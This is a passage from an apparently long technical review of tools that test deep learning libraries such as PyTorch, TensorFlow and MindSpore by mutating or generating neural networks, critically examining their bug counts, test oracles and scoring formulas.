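*MoCo* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2024) starts from nine program files, each of which builds, trains and evaluates a model. It removes the code for each hidden layer, leaving a template with empty slots, then refills the slots one at a time and runs the program after each step. When it puts a piece of code back, it can substitute a different function, change one setting to another legal value, or give a setting a value just outside its legal range. GPT-4 extracted the legal ranges from the libraries' documentation.

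To replace a function, MoCo scores each alternative by how closely its description and parameter list match the original's, then picks one at random with probability proportional to its score. For LSTM, a layer that processes sequences, the paper lists three alternatives with scores of 0.72, 0.64 and 0.63. If these are the only candidates, their probabilities are 36, 32 and 32 per cent, so the scores hardly affect the choice.

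The number of programs grows quickly. Four versions of each piece and five slots would give 1,365 programs, including the bare template but not programs with illegal settings. MoCo therefore keeps only half of the working programs at each level, spread across different functions and types of setting, which reduces the total to about 125.

Under MoCo's test oracle, a program with a legal new piece should run, and one with an illegal setting should raise an error. This check does not need a second library, so MoCo can test Jittor, a library from Tsinghua University that has no Keras interface. A failure points to the piece that MoCo has just inserted. But the oracle cannot detect a program that runs normally and returns wrong numbers, so it would have missed the misplaced ε in CNTK's batch normalisation.

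MoCo does not guarantee that the pieces fit either. In the three-layer example, it would insert the pooling layer and, when the program failed, report a possible bug that a person would have to dismiss. Of its distinct reports, 68.7 per cent concerned real bugs. Mistakes in the generated code, including pieces that did not fit the surrounding code, caused most of the false alarms.

MoCo found 64 new bugs, 39 of them in Jittor, 14 in PyTorch and 11 in TensorFlow. Forty were missing checks for illegal settings. For example, a TensorFlow activation layer accepted a negative slope. As with the bugs Audee found, many of these would also show up in a single call with a bad argument. Others depended on context, such as a PyTorch convolution bug that occurred with one type of padding when the input was a single image instead of a batch. PyTorch's developers fixed that bug.

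The replacements increased the number of Keras layers under test from 12 to 95, but the tests executed only 22 per cent more lines of TensorFlow's C and C++ code, because layers often share underlying operators. Ji and colleagues re-ran Muffin with its published settings on TensorFlow 2.0.0 and found only the bug in binary cross-entropy.

### Models that nobody would build

Assembled models gain their wider range by giving up the resemblance to real networks that led Pham and colleagues to test with published ones. A developer might reasonably ignore a failure that occurs only with a strange combination of operators. Gu and colleagues answer that a test model does not have to perform well at any task, because that is not the purpose of a testing tool. This is true of differential testing, but it leaves open whether users will ever encounter the bug.

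*NNSmith* offers more direct evidence. One month after Liu and colleagues reported a bug in how TVM imported certain matrix multiplications, users of real models hit the same bug and pressed for a fix. PyTorch's developers told the team that its bugs "don't look like specially fuzzed set that's impossible to see in practice". The researchers chose these favourable examples themselves, but the examples do show that an artificial model can expose a practical problem.

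Confirmation rates point the same way:

| Tool | New bugs | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSmith | 72 | 58 | 51 |
| NeuRI | 100 | 81 | 51 |
| MoCo | 64 | 51 | 13 |
| Gandalf | 49 | 21 | 2 |

Developers confirmed about four-fifths of the bugs from NNSmith, NeuRI and MoCo, a larger share than for COMET, LEMON or Audee. The libraries differ too much for a strict ranking, but developers clearly did not dismiss the reports because the models were artificial. (Gandalf's abstract says that developers confirmed most of its bugs, but the body of the paper gives 21.)

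The test models' small size is a more serious limitation than their strangeness. NNSmith's models have ten operators by default and NeuRI's have five. Liu and colleagues found that going from five to 13 operators changed branch coverage by only about 0.1 per cent, and small models make failures easier to diagnose. But like COMET's shortened networks, they may miss bugs that appear only after a long run of calculations, and branch coverage does not show that those bugs were missed. MoCo found one memory bug only because it trained many models in succession in the same process and TensorFlow failed to release the memory of finished models.

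## 2024 to 2026: Which bugs developers care about

*DevMuT* opens with a PyTorch bug that developers confirmed but never fixed. NeuRI had reported that a linear layer combined with batch normalisation gave inconsistent results. The developers replied that they would rather fix bugs in real models than in models made by fuzzers, which are programs that generate tests automatically.

In a study posted in June 2025, Mu and colleagues asked which bugs developers treat as urgent, whether tools that mutate models find them, and which mutations work best. Some of the same researchers had already built DevMuT to look for urgent bugs and presented it at a software engineering conference in October 2024.

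### Sorting 3,000 urgent reports

Mu and colleagues collected bug reports filed up to the end of 2023 for MindSpore, PyTorch and TensorFlow. They kept reports with labels that developers give to urgent bugs, then sampled 1,000 per library. Six students sorted the 3,000 reports into seven types and 21 sub-types. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.804, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

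| Type of bug | Share of reports | Largest group within it |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 25.7% | Failed interface calls and crashes in complex programs, 13.2% |
| Faulty or missing functions | 17.4% | Missing functions and version conflicts, 8.7% |
| Performance | 16.0% | Slow execution, 9.4% |
| Resources | 15.6% | Memory and GPU errors, 13.0% |
| Installation and deployment | 11.7% | Compatibility errors, 4.0% |
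| Accuracy | 10.0% | Inconsistent outputs, 5.8% |
| Documentation | 3.6% | Wrong descriptions, 2.7% |

Memory and GPU errors are the largest sub-type, since the 13.2 per cent for crashes combines two sub-types. The labels differ in meaning between libraries. PyTorch has a "high priority" label and MindSpore has "Main" and "Serious", but for TensorFlow the team used a label that only marks a report as a bug. They checked 1,500 of these reports and concluded that developers considered over 90 per cent of them high priority. A third of the sample therefore depends on how the team interpreted the discussions.

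Mu and colleagues conclude that developers are more concerned about performance, such as abnormal loss during training, than about accuracy. Their numbers support this only if slow execution counts as performance, because abnormal loss and poor evaluation results together make up 6.7 per cent of the reports, against 10.0 per cent for accuracy. Each kind's share of the reports also depends on how often that kind of bug occurs. To show that developers care more about one kind, the team would have to compare the proportion of each kind labelled urgent.

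Wrong results are much more prominent in a later count. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 296 high-priority PyTorch reports from April 2024 to April 2025. Wrong outputs from torch.compile, the part of PyTorch that rewrites models to run faster, made up 19.2 per cent of the reports, almost the same share as crashes in the same compiler. One such bug stopped the language model OLMo from converging in training. The visible symptom would have been an abnormal loss, which Mu and colleagues class as a performance problem, although a wrong calculation caused it.

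### The earlier tools on 23 models

Mu and colleagues then ran CRADLE, LEMON and COMET on 23 networks, 12 from earlier studies and 11 in wide industrial use, with 100 rounds of mutation for each. They could not run Audee because its code is not public. CRADLE found nothing. LEMON reported two NaN results and two crashes, but only one of these four reports was a real bug, a NaN. COMET, as described earlier, reported 320 crashes, only six of them distinct, and four confirmed NaN bugs. None of the tools reported an inconsistency.

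This is a poor result, but the test was small. A hundred rounds on 23 networks give about 2,300 mutants per tool, while NeuRI ran more than 100,000 models in four hours. Some of the libraries also needed conversion programs to load the mutants, and the experiments on individual mutation rules produced no results for TensorFlow because the conversions failed.

The two papers also disagree about whether COMET can run on the newer industrial networks. *DevMuT* reports that these networks' more complex structures always make COMET crash, and therefore compares the tools only on the 12 older ones. Mu and colleagues report running COMET on all 23 networks without changing its code. If *DevMuT* is right, some of the 320 crashes may have come from COMET itself.

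Across the re-runs and the tools' original papers, Mu and colleagues counted 34 bugs of a high-priority type. Thirteen were crashes caused by wrong parameter settings, six were NaN outputs, five were inconsistencies and four were other wrong outputs. The team matched confirmed bugs to the 21 sub-types and consulted industry partners, then asked the libraries' developers, who had so far agreed that 13 of the 34 were high priority. The count of 34 is generous, since a bug can share a sub-type with an urgent bug without being urgent itself.

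### What no mutated model reached

The 34 bugs fall into eight of the 21 sub-types. The other 13 account for at least 32 per cent of the sorted reports and at most about half. (The paper combines some of the percentages for crashes, so the exact share is unknown.)

Installation failures and documentation errors make up 15.3 per cent of the reports. The tools could hardly have found them, because they start with a working library and run networks on it. Finding deployment bugs would mean running the networks on other operating systems and processors, and the tools cannot convert and adapt their models for that.

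The gaps in training are more serious, because a mutated network could expose these bugs if the tool trained it. CRADLE, LEMON, Audee and COMET compare the outputs of finished networks, so they miss a loss that stops falling, a trained model that performs worse in one library than in another, and a crash after hours of training. They also don't monitor the processor, so they miss idle processors and programs that hang. Muffin checks the loss and gradients, but Mu and colleagues left it out because it builds its own models. Muffin's check covers a single training step, so it would miss a problem that develops over many.

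### Illegal mutants and disagreement by rule

Mu and colleagues compared 14 mutation rules by applying each one separately and then all of them together. They call a mutant illegal if it crashes or produces numbers outside the usable range for reasons other than a bug in the library. They also measured the average disagreement between pairs of libraries after removing outliers.

| Mutation rule | Illegal mutants | MindSpore–PyTorch | ONNX–PyTorch | MindSpore–ONNX |
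|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer addition | 24.2% | 409.5 | 195.7 | 337.0 |
| Activation function removal | 17.8% | 215.3 | 167.6 | 333.9 |
| Layer copy | 17.5% | 68.4 | 20.0 | 104.3 |
| Parameter change | 36.3% | 37.3 | 353.0 | 22.8 |
| Neuron activation inverse | 18.2% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Layer switch | 15.9% | 2.6 | 16.3 | 16.2 |
| Gaussian fuzzing | 30.9% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Neuron effect blocking | 18.2% | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
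| Neuron switch | 18.2% | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Tensor shape change | 15.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Activation function replacement | 15.9% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Weight shuffling | 18.2% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Change in number of dimensions | 26.7% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Layer removal | 15.9% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All rules together | 27.2% | 118.6 | 70.4 | 153.3 |

Gaussian fuzzing has the second-highest share of illegal mutants, after parameter changes, because repeated noise makes the weights larger until the outputs overflow.

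Part of each rate probably has nothing to do with the rule. Shuffling weights cannot make a shape invalid or move any weight outside its old range, yet 18.2 per cent of those mutants were illegal, the same share as for three other weight rules. That share equals two in 11, and the average running times in the same results also look like averages over 11 networks. Two of the networks may therefore have failed regardless of how their weights were changed.

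Mu and colleagues conclude that rules changing a network's structure work better than the others. This was true of adding layers, copying layers and removing activation functions, but removing layers caused less disagreement between MindSpore and PyTorch than any other rule. Most rules ran for up to 100 rounds, but removing layers ran for no more than 50 and removing activation functions for no more than 20.

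The averages for parameter changes also look inconsistent. If they are mean absolute differences, as in the paper's description of the experiment, they cannot all come from the same mutants. MindSpore's outputs differ from PyTorch's by 37.3 on average and from ONNX's by 22.8, so the average difference between PyTorch and ONNX should be at most 60.1, but the reported figure is 353.0. The team may have removed different outliers for each pair.

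### Why large disagreements may not be bugs

These experiments measured disagreement but did not count the bugs each rule exposed. Like Audee's fitness score, the absolute difference between two outputs grows with the size of the outputs. Float32 stores about seven significant digits, so near one billion it can represent only every 64th whole number. Two correct libraries that round a few times in different places could easily differ by several hundred, which is about the average difference for layer addition.

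Repeatedly adding layers produces very large numbers. Mu and colleagues found that 50 additions to DeeplabV3, a network that labels every pixel of an image, could push the outputs beyond float32's usable range. They stopped the runs early enough to avoid many such cases, but a network close to overflowing is still legal and can show an enormous difference. Removing an activation function can have a similar effect if the function had kept the numbers small.

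Overflow also complicates the results on repeated mutation. Mixing several rules eventually produced higher peaks of disagreement than using one rule, though disagreement sometimes fell back to zero after the tool deleted layers. In two-thirds of the results, every mutant that produced NaN appeared in the second half of the run, and all of these were false alarms. Mu and colleagues therefore recommend fewer successive mutations. This is sensible for avoiding false alarms, but the results do not show that early mutants find more bugs.

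The last comparison divided four networks into a backbone, which extracts features from the input, and a task head, which turns those features into an answer. Mutating the backbone caused more disagreement than mutating the head in 61.5 per cent of comparisons. Numbers from the backbone pass through more layers before the output, and each layer can enlarge a rounding difference, so one would expect the backbone to have a modest advantage even without bugs.

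### Seven bugs from a modified COMET

Mu and colleagues used their findings to change COMET's settings and monitored memory use and speed as well as outputs. The new version found seven more bugs. Developers confirmed all seven, rated four as high priority and fixed three.

Four of the seven reports concerned NaN values: one in batch normalisation, one in convolution and two in ReLU6, an activation function that limits its output to between 0 and 6. The two ReLU6 reports have nearly identical descriptions, so they may concern the same fault. A fifth report was about inconsistent results from addition and multiplication in MindSpore.

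The other two were of kinds that the unmodified tool had not found in the re-run. One was the memory failure in MindSpore's padding layer described earlier, which occurred after 50 changes of shape and dimension to VGG16, an image classifier. In the other, 50 changes of shape to OpenPose, which locates body joints in photographs, made the model much slower in MindSpore than in PyTorch. The cause was MindSpore's flattening layer, which took 45.86 per cent longer because it lacked an optimisation. (The paper's summary table assigns these two faults to the opposite layers, but the detailed accounts here and in *DevMuT* agree.)

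Comparing libraries alone would have missed one of the NaN cases, because MindSpore and PyTorch both returned NaN. This happened after the team added noise to the backbone of PatchCore, an anomaly detection network, over six rounds. The result was infinity on a newer Nvidia GPU and an ordinary number on Huawei's Ascend 910 processor. Developers then found a fault in how the underlying system produced its output.

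In the three cases that Mu and colleagues describe in detail, the mutations altered shapes or dimensions or added Gaussian noise. These mutations all ranked low for disagreement, so a tester who kept only the rules with the largest disagreement would have dropped them. The study reports 39 new bugs, 31 of them confirmed, but the re-runs of LEMON and COMET account for only 11 of the 32 found before the changes, and the paper does not list the rest.

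### DevMuT: mutations based on everyday edits

The DevMuT team wanted its mutants to resemble real work, so it interviewed six professionals at large internet companies for about half an hour each. All had more than four years' experience finding and fixing bugs in deep learning libraries. The team turned the edits the interviewees described into seven mutation rules and their advice into nine constraints, six of which limit how the tool applies the rules.

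| Mutation rule | Interviewees who mentioned it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replace part of the network | 6 of 6 | The new part must do the same job |
| Change a shape or number of dimensions | 3 of 6 | From a quarter to four times the original |
| Add or delete layers in sequence | 5 of 6 | At most 20% of the original depth in common image networks |
| Add or delete a parallel branch | 5 of 6 | At most two new branches in one place |
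| Change a parameter | 4 of 6 | Only values that developers recommend |
| Change the loss function | 3 of 6 | One of four loss functions |
| Change the optimiser, which adjusts weights in training | 3 of 6 | One of four optimisers |

In the small network for cats, dogs and horses, DevMuT could change the convolution's filters from 3 by 3 pixels to 5 by 5, because it allows sizes of 3, 5 and 7. It would not use 2 by 2 filters or put a second convolution directly after the first, although the libraries allow both.

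The other three constraints discard finished mutants that take more than three times as long to run as the original network, produce output that exceeds the range of its data type, or have gradients above 100 or below 0.001. The time limit could remove evidence of a bug, since it would also reject a mutant that was slow only because one library handled it badly.

DevMuT's definition of a legal mutant is thus narrower than one based only on each operator's documented requirements. Under DevMuT's constraints, 81.17 per cent of its own mutants were legal, compared with 63.31 per cent of COMET's. COMET was not designed to follow those constraints, and some of its mutants classed as illegal may be valid tests of a library.

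### Choosing the next edit

DevMuT selects rules by double Q-learning, a relative of the method that guides Gandalf. It keeps two estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, of how much reward a rule will eventually bring when applied to a given model. Usually it picks the rule with the highest average of the two, but sometimes it picks one at random. After each mutation it updates one of the estimates, chosen at random. For Q₁ the update is

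Q₁(d, s) ← Q₁(d, s) + α [r + γ Q₂(d′, s′) − Q₁(d, s)].

Here d is the seed model, s the rule, d′ the mutant and r the reward. The rule s′ has the highest Q₁ value for the mutant, α sets the speed of learning, and γ sets the weight of future rewards. Suppose Q₁ is 1.0, the reward is 0.4, the Q₂ value of s′ is 0.5, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The new estimate is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.85, and Q₁ moves a tenth of the way towards it, from 1.0 to 0.985.

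The second estimate guards against over-optimism. Suppose three rules are all worth 0, but random errors make their estimates 1, 0 and −1. A method with one estimate would pick the first rule and value it at 1. If the value comes from a second estimate with independent errors, that value will be 0 on average.

The reward is the mean absolute difference between the final outputs of the seed model and its mutant, or −1 if the mutation fails or breaks a constraint. It does not measure new operators, bugs or disagreement between libraries. It may favour mutants that produce large numbers within the permitted range.

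The team compared this method with random choice and with a Metropolis–Hastings scheme like LEMON's. With double Q-learning, 81.17 per cent of mutants were legal, compared with 73.83 per cent for Metropolis–Hastings and 51.92 per cent for random choice. This advantage is unsurprising because the learner loses reward for every illegal mutant. The comparison covered legality, the variety of the models and the time to generate them, so it does not show that double Q-learning finds more bugs.

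### Checks on training, memory and speed

DevMuT has ten test oracles. Besides crashes and wrong outputs, they cover the training loss, the trained model's performance, running time, and the use of memory and GPUs. The tool first checks all its mutants for bugs, then takes those with the highest rewards and trains them in several libraries.

Two correct libraries will not produce identical losses in every round of training. DevMuT therefore compares the loss curves by dynamic time warping, which lets one curve pause while the other catches up. For loss series x and y, the distance between the first i values of one and the first j of the other is

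D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min{D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)}.

Suppose the losses are (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) in one library and (2, 2, 1, 0.5) in the other. Comparing them round by round gives a total difference of 1.5. Dynamic time warping gives 0, because the second curve is the first delayed by one round. The method avoids false alarms over small delays, but it can hide a bug that makes a network learn more slowly. The separate checks on running time would not catch such a bug if each round took the normal time, although the trained model might perform worse.

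DevMuT takes about 95 seconds to generate a mutant, much like COMET. Looking for bugs with its longer tests then takes about 45 minutes per model, compared with a few seconds for the older tools.

### What the 117 bugs were

The team tested MindSpore, PyTorch and JAX, starting from 29 networks, and reports 117 bugs. Developers confirmed 63 of these, fixed 24 and marked eight as especially valuable.

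| Kind of bug | Number found |
|---|---|
| Crashes | 31 |
| Wrong or invalid outputs | 29 |
| Training loss, model performance or speed | 15 |
| Memory | 11 |
| Found without the ten oracles | 31 |

The last row includes nine documentation errors, so more than a quarter of the total is not evidence that the oracles work. Of the 63 confirmed bugs, 21 appeared during training, more than at any other stage, which supports the decision to train the mutants. On the 12 older networks, DevMuT found 17 bugs (14 confirmed) and COMET found ten (seven confirmed).

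One of the most valued reports involved LeNet-5, a small network that reads digits. Its memory use in MindSpore rose from 0.7 gigabytes to 5.7 after a day and 9.4 after two, because the library kept cached data it no longer needed. Another LeNet-5 model reached about 99 per cent accuracy, but after 164 rounds of training its loss became minus infinity and then NaN, and its accuracy fell to 9.8 per cent. Developers traced this to MindSpore's cross-entropy loss and fixed it. A tool that checked only single predictions would have missed both bugs, but long runs seem to have done more to expose them than any unusual mutation.

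MindSpore's community has used DevMuT since December 2023, which is good evidence that MindSpore's developers find it useful. The evidence is weaker for other libraries, because every bug that the paper describes in detail was in MindSpore or in hardware that runs it. The PyTorch release that the team tested, 1.10.1, also predates torch.compile, which was the source of nearly half of the high-priority PyTorch reports that Li and colleagues later counted.

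The OpenPose and VGG16 cases appear in both DevMuT's 117 bugs and the modified COMET's seven, so adding the totals would count some bugs twice.

### Realistic tests and strange ones

Developers have limited time, which is a reason to prefer realistic tests, but NeuRI's results weaken the case against artificial models. Liu and colleagues report that PyTorch's developers labelled eight of the 85 PyTorch bugs NeuRI found, about 9 per cent, as high priority. These eight were a tenth of all the high-priority bugs in PyTorch's tracker over the four months. DevMuT's eight specially marked bugs are 7 per cent of its total. The labels come from different projects, so the small gap means little, but DevMuT, which imitates developers' edits, did not clearly find a larger share of urgent bugs.

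Testing strange inputs is useful for security because an attacker can choose them deliberately. One of the bugs NeuRI found was in searchsorted, a PyTorch function that looks up values in a sorted list. The function did not check that the positions supplied by the caller were inside the list. A very large position could crash the program, and a carefully chosen one could let an attacker read other data in memory. PyTorch assigned the bug a CVE number, a public identifier for security flaws.

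Similar faults have turned up in other parts of PyTorch. Trail of Bits' *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (2026) lists a heap buffer overflow, which is an access outside the memory set aside for some data, in ExecuTorch, the software that runs PyTorch models on phones and other small devices. Inconsistent checks on tensor dimensions caused the overflow. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) describes a tool that tests operators with values at the edge of what they accept. It found 13 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, most of them memory errors that gave no warning. A tool limited to filter sizes of 3, 5 and 7 would not try many such values.

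PyTorch's *Security Policy* does not count problems that arise from running untrusted models or inputs as vulnerabilities, and it leaves users responsible for isolating those models and inputs. A memory error or crash caused by a malicious network may therefore be a bug but not a security flaw under the policy.

Unusual values matter for silent errors too. Li and colleagues studied 116 bugs that made torch.compile return wrong outputs and that PyTorch's developers had confirmed and fixed. About a third needed an extreme value, a boundary case or a non-default setting to trigger them. They then used a language model to alter existing tests to include the patterns behind these bugs. They found 23 new bugs, all confirmed, and developers marked 14 as high priority. That share is far higher than for NeuRI or DevMuT, but the search targeted a component that was already getting a lot of attention.

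Bugs in edge cases can also survive years of other testing. *Your Fix Is My Exploit* (2025) tried unusual inputs from PyTorch on TensorFlow, where they exposed 27 bugs. Sixteen of these already existed in a release that two earlier fuzzers had tested. Across both libraries, 28 of the bugs caused crashes, which are easy to recognise but do not show how many users the bugs affect.

Developers often give reasons other than the strangeness of the test when they reject a report. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) reports that developers dismissed five of 104 bugs because the numerical differences were too small. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025), developers confirmed about 87 per cent of the bugs and rejected four PyTorch reports because the behaviour matched the documentation or the difference between processors was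 acceptable. Developers also rejected two of NeuRI's reports because the inputs contained NaN, for which the functions have no specified result. Yet developers accepted the modified COMET's reports about NaN in ReLU6, so projects or individual developers differ on when the handling of NaN counts as a bug.

Compiler developers have faced the same question for longer, and their answer depends on the kind of bug. A contributor to LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools, writes in *[RFC] Adding a new GH issue tag for fuzzer-generated issues* that the project usually fixes crashes and wrong results whether or not a fuzzer found them. *[RFC] Guidelines for fuzzer-generated issues* proposes that people who report missed chances to make a program faster should explain the cause and show that it plausibly matters in practice. By these standards, a strange network is a good test for crashes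 and wrong outputs, but a report like the one about MindSpore's slow flattening layer is much more convincing with a realistic model.

The number of fixes is also an imperfect guide to importance. *Progressive bug finding in the open-source of Deep Learning*, an essay by a researcher who has reported more than 200 bugs, calls the number of fixes the most important measure of a testing tool. But it also observes that developers quickly fix crashes from invalid arguments, because the fix is often just one more check, and may leave other bugs unfixed because they lack staff. A tool can therefore get many bugs fixed by finding easy ones, while a serious fault in memory management or a compiler stays open for months.

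## 2025: Scoring test models on several measures at once

DevMuT accepts slow tests because some bugs appear only during long training runs. By contrast, the October 2025 version of *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* presents DLMMM, a tool that gives models lower scores for running slowly. Mu, who led the study of urgent bugs, co-wrote the paper.

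According to the paper, guidance scores should not measure only how badly a model makes libraries fail or disagree. A search can raise such a score by adding operators to a model, because each extra layer may enlarge a difference between libraries. The model then takes longer to run, so the tester can run fewer models in the time available. DLMMM scores every model on three measures and combines them into one number, called fitness.

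Guiding a search by running time is an older idea in general software testing. The fuzzer AFL favours the fastest and smallest input for each element of code coverage, according to *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023). AFL also takes running time into account when it divides its testing time among inputs.

### Three measures of one model

The first measure is bug-detection effectiveness. DLMMM runs the model on several libraries with the same input and takes the largest difference between corresponding output numbers. If one library gives (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and another gives (1.4, 1.6, 0.5), the score is 0.6.

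A crash or a NaN bug leaves no usable difference, so DLMMM substitutes the average of all the numbers in the test input, which is unrelated to the failure. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, this average is about 0.5, so a crash scores lower than the disagreement of 0.6 above. For inputs centred on zero, a crash scores almost zero. Mu and colleagues measured average differences of several hundred after adding layers. A model with outputs that large could score higher than any crash, even if rounding caused the whole difference.

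The second measure is operator-combination variety. DLMMM treats a model as a graph in which the points are tensors and the arrows are operators, and counts the distinct subgraphs that contain two operators. Suppose a small network has five tensors, T1 to T5, and these operators:

- a convolution from T1 to T2
- a ReLU from T2 to T3
- a second convolution from T3 to T4
- a batch normalisation from T2 straight to T4, where the two branches merge
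- a second ReLU from T4 to T5.

If two operators form a subgraph only when they share a tensor, the pairs are as follows.

| Shared tensor | Pairs of operators |
|---|---|
| T2 | Convolution then ReLU; convolution then batch normalisation; ReLU and batch normalisation branching |
| T3 | ReLU then convolution |
| T4 | Convolution then ReLU; batch normalisation then ReLU; convolution and batch normalisation merging |

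That makes seven pairs, but "convolution then ReLU" occurs twice, so the variety is six. COMET's sequence measure counts only pairs in which one operator feeds the next, so it leaves out the branching and merging pairs.

The new measure ignores parameter values, shapes and data types, which COMET recorded, so it treats a convolution with two filters the same as one with five. It also scores each model separately, so a pair that DLMMM has already tested a thousand times adds as much to the score as one it has never tried. COMET and GraphFuzz instead keep a running total over all their models. Variety also rises very quickly with branching. A chain needs at least 65 operators to contain 64 pairs, but 12 different operators that all start from the same tensor make 66.

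The third measure is the time the model takes to run.

### From three measures to one number

DLMMM combines the measures with CRITIC, a method from 1995 that calculates weights from the data instead of asking experts for them. A measure gets more weight if it varies a lot between models and if it tends not to rise and fall with the other measures. After each test, DLMMM does the following with the results of all the models so far:

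1. It replaces each running time t by 1/t, so that faster models score higher.
2. It normalises each value x by dividing it by the square root of the sum of the squares for that measure. Call the result z.
3. It computes the standard deviation of each measure q over the m models, σ_q = √(Σ(z − z̄)² / (m − 1)), where z̄ is the mean of z.
4. It computes how far each measure conflicts with the others, f_q = Σ(1 − r), where r is the correlation with each other measure in turn.
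5. It sets the weights, w_q = σ_q f_q / Σ(σf), so that they add up to 1.
6. It computes fitness = Σ w_q x_q.

The paper's version of the third formula has no square. Without it, every weight would be undefined, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. Wang, Nabavi and Rangaiah (2024) include the square when they give the standard formula in *Selected Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods and Their Applications to Product and System Design*, so the omission is probably a misprint.

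The last formula matters more, because it applies the weights to the original values x rather than the normalised values z. Normalising is meant to stop measures with large numbers from dominating the others. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024) uses CRITIC with the same kind of normalisation to compare fuselage panel designs, and it also uses the normalised values in the final sum.

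In an example with three invented models, CRITIC gives output differences a weight of 0.33, variety 0.23 and speed 0.44. Speed gets the most weight because it conflicts with both of the other measures.

| Model | Largest difference | Variety | Seconds | Fitness as printed | Fitness from normalised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 4.91 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.2 | 40 | 4 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
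| C | 0.6 | 60 | 5 | 14.25 | 0.64 |

With normalised values, A scores higher than B because it runs twice as fast. With the printed formula, B scores nearly twice as much as A, and variety makes up about 95 per cent or more of every total. Two extra operator pairs add 0.47 to the score, more than the 0.35 a model would gain by running in one second instead of five. If the tool's code follows the printed formula, fitness depends almost entirely on the number of operator pairs, except when the libraries' outputs differ by tens or hundreds.

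### Where the guidance acts

DLMMM does not start from published networks. It builds a chain of identity operators, which pass a tensor on unchanged, and the tester decides how long the chain is. Mutating this chain and its descendants fills a pool of seed models. A round of testing then goes like this:

1. DLMMM picks a seed model by tournament. It draws k models from the pool and takes the one with the highest fitness, repeating this until it has k winners.
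2. It picks a tensor at random, and then a later tensor, also at random.
3. It chooses an operator to run from the first tensor to the second. The chance of each operator is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
4. It checks that the graph is still connected and has one input and one output. If not, it goes back to the second step.
5. It runs the mutant on the libraries and adds the change in fitness, from seed model to mutant, to the weight of the operator it chose.

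One of the options in the third step is "None", meaning no operator. If nothing connected the two tensors, choosing a convolution inserts one. If a ReLU connected them, choosing a convolution replaces the ReLU and choosing "None" deletes it. A single draw therefore determines both the mutation rule and its details.

The paper calls this multi-level guidance because fitness is meant to influence the seed model, the rule and the rule's details. But it also says that k is usually 1, to save time. A tournament with one entrant is a random draw, so fitness then has no effect on the choice of seed model. The place of the mutation is also random. Fitness can still act through the operator weights, but these affect the choice of rule only by making deletion more or less likely.

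The weights are still an addition, because LEMON and COMET learn which rules do well but not which layer to insert when the rule is to insert one. Suppose three operators each have a weight of 1, and inserting a convolution raises fitness by 2. The convolution's weight becomes 3, and its chance of selection rises from 33 to 60 per cent. If fitness fell by 2 instead, the weight would be −1, which can't be used as a probability, and the update formula has no lower limit to prevent this. With the printed version of fitness, losing a few operator pairs could be enough to make a weight negative.

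### Does variety go with bugs?

The team based its case for the three measures on a preliminary study. It ran LEMON, Muffin, COMET and Gandalf for six hours each, then ran the models they generated on TensorFlow, PyTorch and MindSpore with identical random inputs. It then computed correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

| Correlation of variety with | Muffin | COMET | Gandalf |
|---|---|---|---|
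| Bug-detection score | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Running time | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The paper calls a correlation above 0.2 relatively strong and concludes that variety makes a model better at detecting bugs. It attributes Gandalf's low correlation to its small models, which average 5.6 operators. But the square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is 4 per cent for Muffin, 10 per cent for COMET and less than 1 per cent for Gandalf.

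The bug-detection score also reflects differences that are not bugs. Muffin found no bugs in this study, so its correlation of 0.21 is between variety and differences that the team did not regard as bugs. Models with more operator pairs usually have more operators, and rounding errors can build up over a longer calculation, so a weak correlation would be likely even if unusual combinations exposed nothing. Comparing models with the same number of operators would have been a better test.

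LEMON is missing from the table because it generated only four unique models in six hours. Elsewhere the paper reports that LEMON generated 338 models in six hours, so nearly all of them must have counted as repeats. Five of LEMON's twelve rules change only neurons or weights. This may partly explain the repeats if the team compared models by structure, as it does when it removes duplicate bugs.

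### Time per bug in fast and slow models

The team split each tool's models into a faster and a slower half, which it calls "smaller" and "larger" models, to test whether slow models are worth the time they take. Only COMET and Gandalf had found enough bugs for this comparison.

| Models | Seconds per model | Bugs | Seconds per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, faster half | 92.7 | 7 | 994 |
| COMET, slower half | 195.3 | 12 | 1,220 |
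| Gandalf, faster half | 8.7 | 23 | 110 |
| Gandalf, slower half | 65.1 | 24 | 794 |

(The paper gives 1,195 seconds for COMET's slower half, but its own total of 14,645 seconds divided by 12 bugs is 1,220.)

For COMET the difference is too small to mean much. The faster half of its models took up about a third of the running time, so it would have found about six of the 19 bugs if bugs were proportional to time, and it found seven. The slower models took about twice as long to run but were 1.7 times as likely to reveal a bug, so the two effects nearly cancel.

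Gandalf's result is much clearer. About 8 per cent of the models in both the faster and slower halves revealed a bug, but the slower half took more than seven times as long. This supports preferring fast models, at least for Gandalf. It does not show whether small models are better, because the team sorted the models by time, not by number of operators.

### How 175 bugs were counted

In the main evaluation, DLMMM tested TensorFlow 2.9.0, PyTorch 1.12.0 and MindSpore 2.1.0. It ran for six hours on random inputs and six hours on each of six public data sets, 42 hours in all. Its models had an average variety of 64.25, 250.13 per cent more than the 18.35 achieved by COMET, the best of the four earlier tools. Branching probably explains much of the difference, since DLMMM can put an operator between any two tensors in a model.

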